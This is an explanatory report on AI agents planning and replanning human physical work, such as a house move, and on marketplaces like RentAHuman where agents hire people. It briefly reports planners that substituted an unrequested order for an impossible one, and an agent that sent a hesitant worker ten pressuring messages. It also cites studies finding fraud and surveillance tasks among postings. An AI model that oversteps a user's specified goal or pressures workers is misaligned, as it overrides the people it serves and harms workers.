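The Robot Report argues that 1X should make this its business and sell NEO as a body for remote workers, such as cleaners. A remote cleaner would still be an intermediate worker, and she might notice the damp patch behind the sofa. But her employer would have to pay for both her time and the robot, and the supermarket comparison suggests that this is poor value when someone could do the work in person. It makes more sense where nobody is available locally, or where one operator can look after several robots that rarely need help.

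### Which steps remain with people

The evidence supports a rough division for late 2026, although it won't fit every site.

| Physical step | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Moving standard bins and stowing products in warehouses | People, and increasingly robots | The company controls the objects and the space |
| Stocking supermarket shelves, folding laundry | Mostly people | Robots can do it, but slowly or with frequent failures |
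| Packing a flat, carrying furniture downstairs | People | The objects and rooms vary too much |
| Finding and fixing a fault in a home | People | The repairer has to notice the cause as well as move the parts |

Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* reports that a company called HUMXN subsidises repairs for homeowners who let a worker wearing recording equipment into their homes. The recordings are for training robots, so this part of the table may change.

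Other steps would stay with people for a while even if robots could do them. The law restricts some of them. In Britain, for instance, anyone paid to work on a household gas boiler has to be on an official register. Other steps depend on trust. A tenant may accept a robot in the stairwell but not one whose operator can look around her bedroom. Others need someone present who can answer for the result, as when a landlord and tenant walk through the empty flat and agree on what is damaged. New laws and habits could let robots take over these steps.

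### When workers depart from the plan

A worker who notices something must decide whether to keep to the plan. The best field evidence on how such decisions turn out predates language-model agents. It comes from algorithms that each made one kind of recommendation, so it is only a guide to what would happen with an agent's plans.

In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022), Jiankun Sun and three co-authors studied packers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The packers had instructions from an algorithm on which box to use and what order to put the items in. They departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and on the whole this made packing slower.

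Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why packers departed from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes the packers had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. For example, a packer can feel that a coat will squash into a smaller box. In other cases the instructions were too complicated, and the packers couldn't or wouldn't follow them exactly. Using a bigger box meant they didn't have to work out how to fit the items together.

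The researchers then trained a model to predict which packages the packers would move to a larger box, and changed the recommendation for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, the share of these packages that packers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The new plan was better partly because packers were willing and able to follow it.

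Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a field experiment, published in 2020, at a retailer of car replacement parts. Software recommended what to stock, and the retailer's merchants could override it. Overall, the overrides reduced profit by 5.77%. They reduced profit for mature products but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. A likely explanation is that the software had little sales history for the growing products, so the merchants' knowledge of the market was more useful there than for products with years of sales data.

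Delivery drivers also depart from planned routes, because they know where to park, which streets are blocked in the morning and which customers they can conveniently serve together. In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a competition to predict the order in which drivers would make their stops, rather than to find the shortest route. It used 9,184 routes that Amazon's drivers had driven in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun won by extracting rules from the past routes and adding them as constraints to a route-planning program. Their success shows that drivers' choices are regular enough to learn from, but not that each choice saved time, since nobody drove the same route on the same day in the planned order.

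In a 2009 study, Robert Fildes and three co-authors examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where staff could adjust a computer's figures. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, but small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that staff were too optimistic. People probably need a definite reason to make a large change, such as a promotion that isn't in the computer's data, but may make a small one just to feel that they have done something.

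People are also poor at recognising when their own information matters. In an online experiment published in 2025, Maya Balakrishnan, Kris Ferreira and Jordan Tong asked participants to predict demand for products with the help of an algorithm. Participants sometimes knew something the algorithm did not, but they tended to mix their own prediction with the algorithm's in the same proportion every time. They therefore changed its prediction too little when they knew more and too much when they didn't. Telling them what information the algorithm used cut their errors by 25%.

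A moving company can easily do the same by having its agent state the assumptions behind a plan. If the agent writes "this plan assumes that the sofa is 85 cm deep and the stairs are 90 cm wide", a mover who finds narrower stairs knows that the agent didn't have this information. If she just dislikes carrying sofas before boxes, she can see that the agent already considered the order.

No field experiment yet seems to have measured what happens when workers override a plan from a language-model agent. The results could differ from those of the older studies, because an agent can ask workers for a reason and understand the answer, which the algorithm at Alibaba could not. The agent may also sound so convincing that workers ignore what they can see. The older studies agree that departures from a plan tend to help when the worker has relevant information that the system lacks, and tend to hurt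 when she is relying only on habit or overconfidence. But a departure may also mean that the plan is too hard to follow, as with the packers.

### Telling a useful departure from a habit

The simplest test is whether the worker can name a fact that the plan lacked. "The lift door is only 70 cm wide" is such a fact, and a photo can confirm it, whereas "I always load the sofa last" is a habit, though there may be a good reason for it. The agent should ask at the time, because a worker who knows how things turned out can easily find a reason.

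A longer record shows whether departures from the recommendations depend on the situation or on the person. Suppose two packers each pack 100 boxes, 20 of them with awkward objects such as lamps, and each packer uses a different box from the recommended one 20 times.

| | Departures for 20 awkward boxes | Departures for 80 ordinary boxes |
|---|---|---|
| First packer | 17 | 3 |
| Second packer | 4 | 16 |

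The first packer is responding to what is in the boxes. The second departs from the plan for a fifth of the boxes regardless of their contents, which looks like habit. If nearly every packer departs from the plan at the same step, the plan is probably wrong or too complicated.

The manager also has to compare results, and a simple average can be badly misleading. Suppose an awkward box takes 12 minutes if the packer follows the plan and 10 if she departs from it, and an ordinary box takes 5. If she departs only for awkward boxes, the recorded averages are 10 minutes for departures and 5 for everything else. A manager looking only at these averages might forbid departures that save two minutes each. The manager should compare awkward boxes only with other awkward boxes. When either choice would do little harm, the manager can also ask packers to follow the plan for a random half of the boxes.

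Workers can be overconfident when they estimate in advance how much a shortcut will help. If a crew leader expects each of her shortcuts to save 20 minutes, but they save an average of 2 minutes over ten moves, she should still use them, but nobody should use her estimates to schedule the van.

### When to act and when to ask

Records come too late for the worker who has to decide now. Let q be the chance that she is right to depart, G the gain if she is right, and L the loss if she is wrong. Departing is better than following the plan if

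qG > (1 − q)L, or equivalently q > L / (G + L).

Suppose the packer has instructions to leave the microwave because it belongs to the landlord, but she finds a receipt with the tenant's name on it. Taking the microwave would save a $30 second trip if it is the tenant's, but cost $200 if it is the landlord's. To justify taking it, she would have to be more than 87% sure it is the tenant's.

She can also ring the tenant. If a call would settle the matter, it is better than departing from her instructions on her own judgement whenever the expected loss from a mistake, (1 − q)L, is more than the cost of the call. At 95% certainty, the expected loss is 0.05 × $200 = $10, so a call that takes $2 of her time is worth making. A badly chosen box might cost only $1, so even if she is just 50% sure, the expected loss is 50 cents and she shouldn't interrupt anyone. The permissions in the packer's instructions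 are based on this calculation, which is why she may choose how to fill the boxes but has to ask before throwing anything away.

The same limits make sense for an agent that directs robots. In tests by Liu and colleagues, planners with more information sometimes replaced an impossible order with a plausible one that nobody had requested. Their checking program therefore does not change a destination the user specified just to make the plan work. Similarly, a mover may find another way to get a sofa down the stairs, but shouldn't deliver it to a different address because that is easier.

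### Putting departures into the next plan

A departure from the plan improves later plans only if somebody records what was different and what the worker did about it. If the worker writes only "Took 40 minutes longer", the agent can only allow more time, perhaps at every address. If the note is "The sofa did not fit past the second landing, so we took its feet off", the agent can ask about landings before later jobs, have the workers bring a screwdriver and allow ten minutes to remove the feet.

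The agent then has to decide how widely the lesson applies. A narrow landing matters for every later move in that building. If crews report the same problem in several buildings of the same age, the agent can ask for measurements before it books a van for any of them. If packers keep abandoning a complicated arrangement of boxes, the agent may need to plan a simpler one, even if it wastes some space.

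Robots can learn from spoken corrections in a similar way. People talked the π0.7 robot through new tasks step by step, and the researchers then used those instructions to train a second model to instruct the robot instead. The second model did roughly as well as the live coach, without any further demonstrations of the movements.

Copying whatever workers do is risky because software can learn bad habits as easily as good ones. Sun and colleagues avoided this by testing the changed recommendations against the old ones on randomly assigned orders. A small moving company won't have enough moves for such an experiment, but it can try a change on its next ten moves and compare them with similar earlier ones.

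The agent should also store when and where somebody observed each fact. If it records only that the lift is out of order, it may keep sending crews up the stairs for months after the building manager has the lift repaired.

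## Replanning when something goes wrong

Suppose the move is on schedule until 10:30, when the van driver sends the agent a message. The previous job has overrun, and the driver will arrive at 12:30 instead of 11:00. The agent now goes through a loop:

1. A person or a sensor reports an event. Here it is the driver, but it could be a tracker in the van.
2. The agent updates the task graph, so that loading cannot start before 12:30.
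3. It recalculates the times of all the steps that depend on loading and finds which deadlines are now at risk.
4. It looks for a change that would meet them, and asks people on site for facts it lacks.
5. It changes the plan, tells the people affected, and checks that they have got the message.

The factory system of Vieira da Silva and colleagues uses a similar loop when somebody reports a change, such as a failed machine. All five tests of this kind ended with a workable plan.

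The third step is larger than it looks. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, calculates how far trouble spreads through a plan. If one step chosen at random goes wrong, the average number of steps to recheck, including that one, is

1 + R/n,

where n is the number of steps and R is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or through steps in between. The move has 8 steps and 21 such pairs, so the average is about 3.6. It would be 1 if the steps were all independent and 4.5 if they formed a single chain. A late van is worse than average because five steps depend on loading, so the agent has to recheck six of the eight.

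### The van that comes at 12:30

The tenant has the lift until 13:00, and it is free again from 15:00 to 17:00. If the crew waits for the van, it can load for half an hour before losing the lift, then finish the remaining hour of loading from 15:00 to 16:00. Cleaning would then end at 18:00 and the key handover at 18:30, half an hour after the landlord's deadline.

A second cleaner would halve the cleaning time, which would be enough to meet the deadline, but the tenant would have to pay extra. The movers could also use the wait to take everything down to the lobby between 11:00 and 12:30. The flat would then be empty when the cleaner arrives, and loading from the lobby would take only an hour.

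| Response | Old flat empty | Keys handed over | Move ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van | 16:00 | 18:30 | 19:00 |
| Wait, and hire a second cleaner | 16:00 | 17:30 | 19:00 |
| Carry everything to the lobby | 12:30 | 15:00 | 16:30 |

The agent can work out the threatened deadline and the times in this table without being there, but it can't tell whether the lobby is free, whether the boxes would block a fire exit, or whether the building manager would object. The packer is already in the building, so the agent can ask her for a photo of the lobby while it rings the manager.

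The answer is useful only for a limited time. If the movers start carrying by 11:30, they finish before they lose the lift. If they start at noon, they get two thirds of the load down by 13:00 and the rest by 15:30, and the landlord gets the keys at 18:00 with no time to spare. If they start after noon, they miss the deadline even if they use the lobby.

Early notice of a problem helps only if the agent acts on it. One of the planning problems in *REALM-Bench* (Geng and Chang, 2025) was a family Thanksgiving dinner with a delayed flight. The delay was known hours before the plane was due, but the language-model systems of the time started to react only at the original arrival time.

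### Repairing the plan or building a new one

Carrying everything to the lobby is a repair to the existing schedule. It changes what the crew does and delays the work at the new flat, but the cleaner and the landlord keep their appointments. The agent could instead rebuild the whole schedule from the new facts. It might find something better, such as another company with a van free at 11:30, but more people would have to change their plans, and some may already have acted on the old ones.

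Researchers compared these approaches long before language models could plan. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) cites work from as early as 1990 on making the smallest possible change to a plan, and work on replanning from scratch. In a 2006 experiment by Maria Fox and three co-authors, which Tewari cites, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of a plan, while replanning from scratch changed 66.0%. Changes to the first step are especially disruptive because people may already be carrying it out.

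Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, compared the three approaches on travel itineraries after a flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. They used 500 cases with one disruption, a quarter of them impossible to fix, and 200 cases with two or three disruptions at once. In the rebuilding method, a language model extracted the traveller's requirements and a solver made a new itinerary. In the repair method, a conventional planning program repaired the old itinerary. In the third method, a language model edited the old itinerary directly. The table gives the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model.

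| Method | Success, one disruption | Old plan kept | Success, several disruptions | Old plan kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| Repair | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Editing by the model | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |

After one disruption, rebuilding and repair succeeded equally often, but a successful rebuild made 6.6 changes on average and a repair made one. After several disruptions, rebuilding did slightly better but made about nine changes instead of two. It probably changed more than it needed to, because the solver had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary. The cases were easier than a move in one way, since all the disruptions were known at once and nobody had started travelling.

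Tewari gives a rule for choosing. Let Q be how much better the rebuilt plan is, in money, r the number of arrangements a repair would change, b the number a rebuild would change, and s the average cost to people of each change. If computing costs are negligible, repair is better when

s(b − r) > Q.

Suppose rebuilding the schedule would save $60 more of the crew's time than repairing it, but would change seven arrangements instead of two. Repair is better if each of the five extra changes costs people more than $12. A cleaner who has turned down another job to be there at 12:30 could easily lose more than that.

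The rule also predicts that when a new schedule takes almost no effort to produce, the only reason to keep a slightly worse one is that other people rely on it. An agent that gives no weight to disrupting them will therefore rebuild the plan after almost every delay. This is a mathematical result, and Tewari has no data on how much a change burdens the people affected, so a moving company would have to estimate s itself.

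### Who decides

A mover on the stairs can see things the agent can't, but she may not know who is waiting for her to finish. The agent can find that out from the task graph. Neither of them knows how much the tenant would pay to return the keys on time. Each decision should go to whoever can judge its consequences, which gives the following rule:

- The **worker** decides if the change stays within her step's slack and she can undo it. Nobody else's times move, and she can correct a mistake.
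- The **agent** decides if the change affects other steps, because it knows which bookings and people depend on them.
- The **client**, here the tenant, decides if the change affects the goal, the price or the risk.

Some changes fit more than one of these descriptions, so it is safest to check first whether the client should decide. Sawing the legs off a wardrobe might take two minutes and delay nobody, but the crew can't undo it, so the tenant should decide.

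| Proposed change | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spend another half hour taking furniture apart | Worker | The step has more than half an hour of slack |
| Carry everything to the lobby | Agent | It changes loading and the steps after it |
| Hire a second cleaner | Tenant | It raises the price |
| Return the keys at 18:30 | Tenant | It changes what she promised the landlord |
| Leave the boxes unattended in the lobby | Tenant | Somebody might steal them |

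The lobby plan shows how the parts of the rule interact. The agent can choose it only if the building manager gives permission and the crew leader agrees that it is safe. One mover should stay with the boxes, because leaving them unattended would add a risk that the tenant hasn't accepted. The plan keeps the crew an hour longer than planned, compared with three and a half hours if they wait. If the tenant has agreed in advance to pay up to $100 for delays, the agent can go ahead within that limit. Otherwise it has to ask her.

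A worker can use the rule only if she knows her current slack, and the agent has to keep that figure up to date. Under the lobby plan, cleaning and the key handover share an hour and a half of slack. If the cleaner uses an hour of it, the handover has only half an hour left.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler rule. An agent refers a decision to a person if the chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost is over a set limit. The rule covers the price and much of the risk. But moving the cleaner from 12:30 to 16:00 costs little, is reversible and is likely to work, so an agent following the rule could do it without asking whether she is free at 16:00. The rule also doesn't cover decisions that workers initiate, such as a mover's decision to take a different route down the stairs.

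### How well agents replan

Agents that do well when everything works can do much worse after a disruption. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents 400 tasks that required a series of software tools, for example to look up a price and book a flight. They then made selected tools fail and ran the tasks again, with and without a warning in the prompt that tools might fail.

| Model | Success, no failures | Success with failures | With failures and a warning |
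|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 21.9% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 26.4% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 31.2% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8% | 31.1% | 40.8% |

Agents that had been warned recovered 81% of the time when a tool failed temporarily and returned an error message, but only about 28% of the time when it temporarily returned a well-formed but wrong result. A tracker that has lost its signal and still displays the van's last position would be failing in the second way. The crew can see that there is no van outside, so the agent should ask them to confirm its arrival.

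*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks where the situation changed partway through, for instance because ticket prices moved or a road closed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.4% of the 227 tasks. The models coped fairly well when a time window closed or a resource had to come from somewhere else. They did much worse when one failure caused others or when a handoff between places or times went wrong, both of which happen when a van is late.

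Hui and colleagues found that agents often kept acting on outdated information, misread the cause of a problem, or changed the plan without checking that the new one met all the requirements. Training can reduce these mistakes. A small model's score rose from 10.6% to 25.1% after it was trained partly on examples with such errors removed.

Both tests used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Stronger models have since come out, so the percentages probably understate what agents can do now. The tests also ran entirely in software, so they didn't involve people carrying out the new plan or misunderstanding messages about it.

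### Waiting for an answer

The lobby plan depends on replies from at least two people. The best figures on how long agents wait for people come from programming. In SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of sessions with the coding agents Claude and Codex, the median wait for a person's next message is 86 seconds. One wait in ten lasts more than about 15 minutes, and one in a hundred lasts more than 11 hours. Waits of over an hour are rare but make up about 90% of the total waiting time.

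If the packer and the building manager replied as quickly as programmers do, each would have a 5% to 10% chance of not replying within half an hour. The comparison is rough, because the programmers' reply times include nights and weekends, and many of their messages are new requests rather than answers. But a programmer usually has the agent on screen, while a mover may be carrying a washing machine.

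An agent can wait for a person's answer without using much compute. *The Agent Board* (2026) describes a system in which an agent posts a question and then stops until the answer arrives. However long the wait, the agent needs only one call to the language model to ask and one to resume. The person becomes "a participant who happens to be slow", which is close to the idea of an intermediate worker. But the crew still has to be paid during the wait. With three movers earning $25 an hour each, 15 minutes costs about $19.

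Many agents already in use avoid the problem because their work isn't urgent. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), the most common limit on how long an agent could take was a matter of minutes, and some systems handled requests in hourly or overnight batches, which would be too slow for a crew with half an hour left in the lift.

An agent often benefits from asking a person for help before it is stuck. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. Each agent can ask her, search for the answer itself, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking sooner, because the person can reply while it works. If the agent finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that also took into account how agents' questions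 delayed one another cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct.

For the late van, this means the agent asks about the lobby at 10:30 and searches the building's rules while it waits for an answer. If the rules forbid leaving furniture in the lobby, the agent can withdraw the question and turn to the second cleaner. A dispatcher who oversees a dozen moves should answer the lobby question before one about tomorrow's parking, even if the parking question came first.

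### Old messages, constant changes and silence

Suppose the agent reacts to the driver's message by moving the cleaner to 16:00. Ten minutes later the building manager approves the lobby plan, and the agent moves the cleaner back to 12:30. If she reads only the agent's first message, she arrives at 16:00 and the landlord gets the keys at 18:30, although the movers emptied the flat in time.

The agent should have waited for the manager's answer before writing to the cleaner. If a message it has sent turns out to be wrong, the agent should send a correction, identify the message being replaced and ask for a reply. It should treat the cleaner's new time as unconfirmed until she replies. It can also check an instruction again just before somebody acts on it, as Liu and colleagues' program did with orders to robots.

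Constant changes are a different problem, because every message may be correct when the agent sends it. If the driver's estimate goes from 12:30 to 12:10 and then to 12:45, an agent that sends out a new schedule each time gives the crew three loading times in an hour. People may then stop reading the messages. In Tewari's model, when every revision carries a penalty, the best policy is to leave a slightly outdated plan alone until the mismatch is large enough to justify changing it. The crew doesn't need to stop carrying boxes to the lobby because the van will be another 15 minutes late.

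Some experimental evidence supports replanning less often. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent working with a partner in a simulated environment replanned only when the partner's behaviour contradicted its expectations. It did about as well as agents that replanned every ten steps or whenever the partner finished something, and it changed its plan far less often.

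Tewari assumes that each repair makes the plan a little harder to work with, so after enough repairs a fresh plan is worth the disturbance. In a move, that point might come when the crew leader has to read five messages to find out what happens next. The agent should then send everyone a complete schedule that replaces the earlier messages.

A worker's silence is harder to interpret. If the packer doesn't answer the question about the lobby, she may be busy, her phone may be dead, or she may have gone out to buy tape. The agent shouldn't take her silence as a yes. It should set a deadline for her reply, such as 10:45, and if she misses it, ring her, then the crew leader, then the building manager. The boxes should stay upstairs until somebody confirms that the lobby is free.

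A missing message can also be a sign of a problem. If the crew leader was supposed to send a message when carrying began at 11:00, and nothing has arrived by 11:10, the agent should treat the missing message as an event and start the loop again. It then still has time to find out that the lift is stuck and warn the tenant. If it learns of the problem only when the driver arrives at 12:30 and finds an empty lobby, it can no longer meet the landlord's deadline without extra help or more time.

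## Hiring people, checking their work and answering for it

If the building manager won't allow boxes in the lobby, the tenant may agree to pay for a second cleaner, and the agent has until 16:00 to find one. The agent will be hiring a stranger whose work it can't see, and the cleaner will have to trust software to pay her.

Online marketplaces handle hiring, checking and payment in a fixed order. The agent posts the task with a price, a place, a time and the proof it requires. Cleaners apply, and the agent chooses one by her ratings, rate and distance. The platform takes the money from the tenant and holds it in escrow, where neither side can touch it until the job is over. The cleaner does the work and sends her proof. If the tenant or her agent accepts it, the platform pays the cleaner, and if not, there is a dispute.

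RentAHuman is a marketplace that opened in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people. The requester specifies the task and the proof required, chooses somebody nearby or lets an agent choose, and releases the money from escrow after reviewing the evidence. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) reports that an agent could also review the evidence, and that payment was automatic once the agent had confirmed the result.

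EpochX has more explicit rules about money. When somebody posts a task with a bounty b, the platform locks that amount. Whoever claims the task can split it into n subtasks and offer bounties for them, as long as

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ b.

Suppose the tenant posts the move for 600 credits, and the agent has promised 300 to the crew, 100 to the packer and 60 to the first cleaner. That leaves 140, so the agent can offer a second cleaner 40 without asking the tenant for more. The cap prevents an agent from promising money that nobody has set aside.

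However, the credits are EpochX's own unit. Wang and colleagues plan to explore linking them to digital currencies, but a cleaner needs pay she can spend on rent. EpochX also rewards the creator of a skill, such as a program for making videos, each time somebody reuses it. The reward formula covers only skills, so it wouldn't reward a mover for noting that sofas don't fit past the second landing, though others could reuse that note too.

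### When the client rejects good work

In EpochX, the solver receives the whole bounty if the requester accepts the result and nothing otherwise. A cleaner who does everything except the oven therefore gets nothing if the requester rejects the work and doesn't let her finish. The writer of the paper on Japanese trade unions was able to revise it and got paid. But a cleaner can't come back once the landlord has the keys, and by then the tenant has benefited from a mostly clean flat.

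Splitting the job creates another risk. According to Wang and colleagues, a subtask has economic value only if it is part of work that whoever requested the original task accepts. On a strict reading, the packer is paid only if the tenant accepts the whole move. If four other workers each have a 95% chance of doing their part acceptably, and their mistakes are independent, a packer who makes no mistakes gets paid only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). On a loose reading, the agent's owner pays her for her own step and takes the loss if the tenant rejects the move. The formulas don't settle which reading is right. The loose one is fairer, because the owner's agent chose the other workers and the packer may never have met them.

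The same question arises when the plan is faulty. Suppose the agent fails to tell the packer that the microwave belongs to the landlord, she packs it, and the tenant rejects her work. She followed her instructions, so the party whose agent wrote them should bear the loss. To apply this rule, the platform has to keep the version of the instructions she received. EpochX records task states and intermediate results, and those records could serve this purpose.

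Even rare checking mistakes are expensive for workers. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of good work, a cleaner who charges $40 loses an average of $2 per job and would have to charge about $42 to make up for it. The requester has little reason to fix the problem, because each wrong rejection saves them $40. Someone else should therefore be able to decide disputes. EpochX's payment formula has no step for this. On CrowdPlat, a freelance marketplace, clients can withhold money from escrow, but CrowdPlat can still pay the freelancer if it decides that the work met the requirements (*I'm not satisfied with the services*, CrowdPlat help page).

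Escrow also fails to protect people who do the work before anybody has hired them. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) describe how one of them applied for a RentAHuman task to follow an Instagram page. He followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted his application, so no payment was due. Of 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no recorded worker. They think this suggests that requesters often get the work and disappear. But a requester who closed an unwanted task could leave the same record, and Mehta and Deshkumar tried only one task themselves. They propose requiring requesters to pay or formally reject applicants before closing a task.

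### Proof and what it costs the worker

The second cleaner might send a photo of a spotless kitchen. She could have taken it in another flat, and even a genuine photo wouldn't show whether she cleaned the bathroom. RentAHuman's workers typically submit what Becher calls "proof of presence", a photo with a verified time or location. This makes it harder to reuse an old picture, but it still doesn't show whether the worker finished the whole job.

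| Proof | What it can establish | What it misses | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | The kitchen looked clean | Anything outside the picture | People and belongings in the background |
| Location record | Her phone was at the flat from 16:00 to 17:00 | Whether she cleaned anything | Her movements, perhaps before and after the job too |
| Reading, such as the electricity meter | The number she reported | A misread or invented number | Very little |
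| Second person | Somebody else thought the flat was clean | Mistakes both people make, or a favour to a friend | Her work, to another person's judgement |

It is often cheaper to check some of the work than to demand more proof of all of it. Suppose a requester pays $25 for a visit to confirm that a shop exists, and the visit costs the worker $10 in time and bus fare. She could stay at home and invent an answer. If a second person repeats a share a of the visits, and a worker who cheats loses her fee and future work worth V, cheating doesn't pay as long as

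a > 10 / (25 + V).

If the worker has no future work to lose, the requester would have to repeat more than 40% of the visits to check them. If she stands to lose $100 of future work, repeating 8% is enough. A moving company with regular cleaners can therefore check less often than an agent that hires a stranger each time.

In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), human coders read 779 task postings from May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. The table shows how many contained some of the requirements.

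| Requirement | Share of postings |
|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 57.8% |
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
| Photo | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
| Video | 26.6% |
| Use or verification of a personal account | 24.4% |
| Repeated checks | 19.4% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |

YeckehZaare calls these requirements a "proof burden", because a worker can't tell from the price in a posting what she will have to reveal. Some of them may be the task itself, such as a photo when the job is to photograph a shop. On YeckehZaare's scale from 0 to 5, 56.2% of the postings scored 4 or 5, but no workers helped to set the scale. The list of requirements is more informative than the scores, since the high-scoring postings contained 154 different combinations.

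Of the postings labelled as coming from agents or bots, 75.0% asked for at least one of physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55.3% of postings labelled human. YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data, and the agent postings came from only 20 display names. Without research fieldwork, which made up 42% of the agent postings, the remaining difference could easily be chance. Software that can't visit a place would plausibly ask for more proof, but these figures don't establish that it does.

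Software can't yet reliably warn workers when a job posting asks for proof of identity. YeckehZaare's keyword rules found only about one in ten of the postings that did. Zhu and Cai list authenticating workers' evidence without invasive surveillance as a problem researchers still have to solve.

### RentAHuman's first ten months

RentAHuman attracted workers far faster than jobs. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo built it in a day and a half, according to Becher, and launched it with Patricia Tani on 1 February 2026. By 11 March it had more than 590,000 registered workers, and Tani put the number of completed jobs at about 5,500. Even if a different person did each job, fewer than one worker in a hundred had done any.

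The number of profiles has since levelled off. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary from July, puts it at more than 776,000. RentAHuman's home page showed just over 787,000 in December but no count of completed jobs. Liteplo's profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page mentions $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks. The platform takes a cut of each payment but also sells verified accounts for $9.99 a month, so about 2,000 subscribers would produce that revenue even if no tasks were completed.

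The supply of tasks is easy to overestimate. Becher reported 11,300 active bounties in March. On 20 February, the home page had displayed 12,049 bounties, but Mehta and Deshkumar could retrieve only 303 public postings. One posting can have places for many workers. A request to follow a social-media account, for example, might have 500. The 303 postings had exactly 12,049 places in total, so the home page probably showed the number of places rather than postings. Workers had filled between 0.8% and 2.4% of those places, depending on which of Mehta and Deshkumar's totals is right.

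The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the postings offered less than $10. Pay for a completed task isn't the same as hourly pay, because workers also spend time searching, applying and travelling.

The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers tried to earn money on RentAHuman in its first weeks. Ars Technica also ran his account, as *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), and The Decoder summarised it in *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. No agent contacted him, even when he charged only $5 an hour. He applied to listen to a podcast and tweet about it for $10, and heard nothing. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, then sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He then took a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. His contact changed the pickup address while he was in a taxi on the way there,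 and the flyers weren't ready at the new address. All three jobs were advertising for AI start-ups.

Rogers was one person trying a new platform for two days, but the flyer job went wrong for a familiar reason. Nobody had confirmed that the flyers were ready to put up.

By October, people had completed some odd but real tasks. *Hire a human*, an El País article (Pérez Colomé, 2026), describes an artist who paid $70 for somebody to hold a sign in Budapest for two hours. Another requester paid €9 for a video of someone walking in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes, and didn't explain why. El País called the platform's success "symbolic for now", and Liteplo told the newspaper that people who run or use agents post most of the tasks.

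Two competing marketplaces were doing worse. When YeckehZaare searched them in May, one had a single posting and the other had none. In August, the first had no open postings and the second had four.

This record shows that many people will sign up to work for AI agents. It contains little evidence about jobs like the house move, where later steps depend on earlier ones, because holding a sign is usually the whole job.

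### Postings made through software

It is hard to tell how many of the requesters are agents. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 postings (32.7%) reached the platform through software connections. Of these, 47 came through MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools, and 52 through keys that let any program use the site. The other 204 postings came through the website.

The 32.7% figure is not the share of tasks that agents posted, because a person can write a posting and send it through a program, and an agent can operate a web browser. The timing of the postings does suggest automation. The median gap between postings was 4 minutes through software connections and 34 minutes through the website, and one account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. After the launch week, the share of postings from software connections fell to 24.3%.

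Workers can't tell from the platform's labels whether a person or an agent is hiring them, because nobody outside the platform can verify the labels. In February, nearly all postings had a human label, even when they came through MCP. In YeckehZaare's data from May, 676 of the 779 postings had a human label, 72 an agent or bot label, and 31 the label "other".

Mehta and Deshkumar found that some of the postings were for harmful purposes, including account and identity fraud, social media manipulation, and attempts to gather information about places or people. Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 postings, and two coders had independently judged 51 of these to be a security concern. The counts for the separate kinds of abuse add up to only 35, so between about 11% and 17% of all the postings were harmful.

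Mehta and Deshkumar's categories are broad. They classed seven postings as reconnaissance because the job was to ring a public library and confirm its opening hours. They also cite earlier research in which about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary marketplace where people hire people, involved abuse. Their own figures come from two weeks on one new platform, and Zhu and Cai want to see the study repeated elsewhere before anyone generalises from it. The screening rules would probably do worse in practice, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after reading the postings, and a dishonest requester could change the wording.

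### Who the employer is

An AI agent can't be an employer, because no legal system recognises it as a person. According to JURIST, a worker's contract therefore has to be with the agent's developer, the account's owner or the platform.

For the second cleaner, the most likely answer is the tenant. She connected her agent to the platform, and the money is hers. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to make a contract for someone even if no person reviewed what it did. The law therefore covers more than the commentary suggests, at least on whether a contract exists. A worker may still be unable to find the person behind an account. Mehta and Deshkumar found one account that had used three display names.

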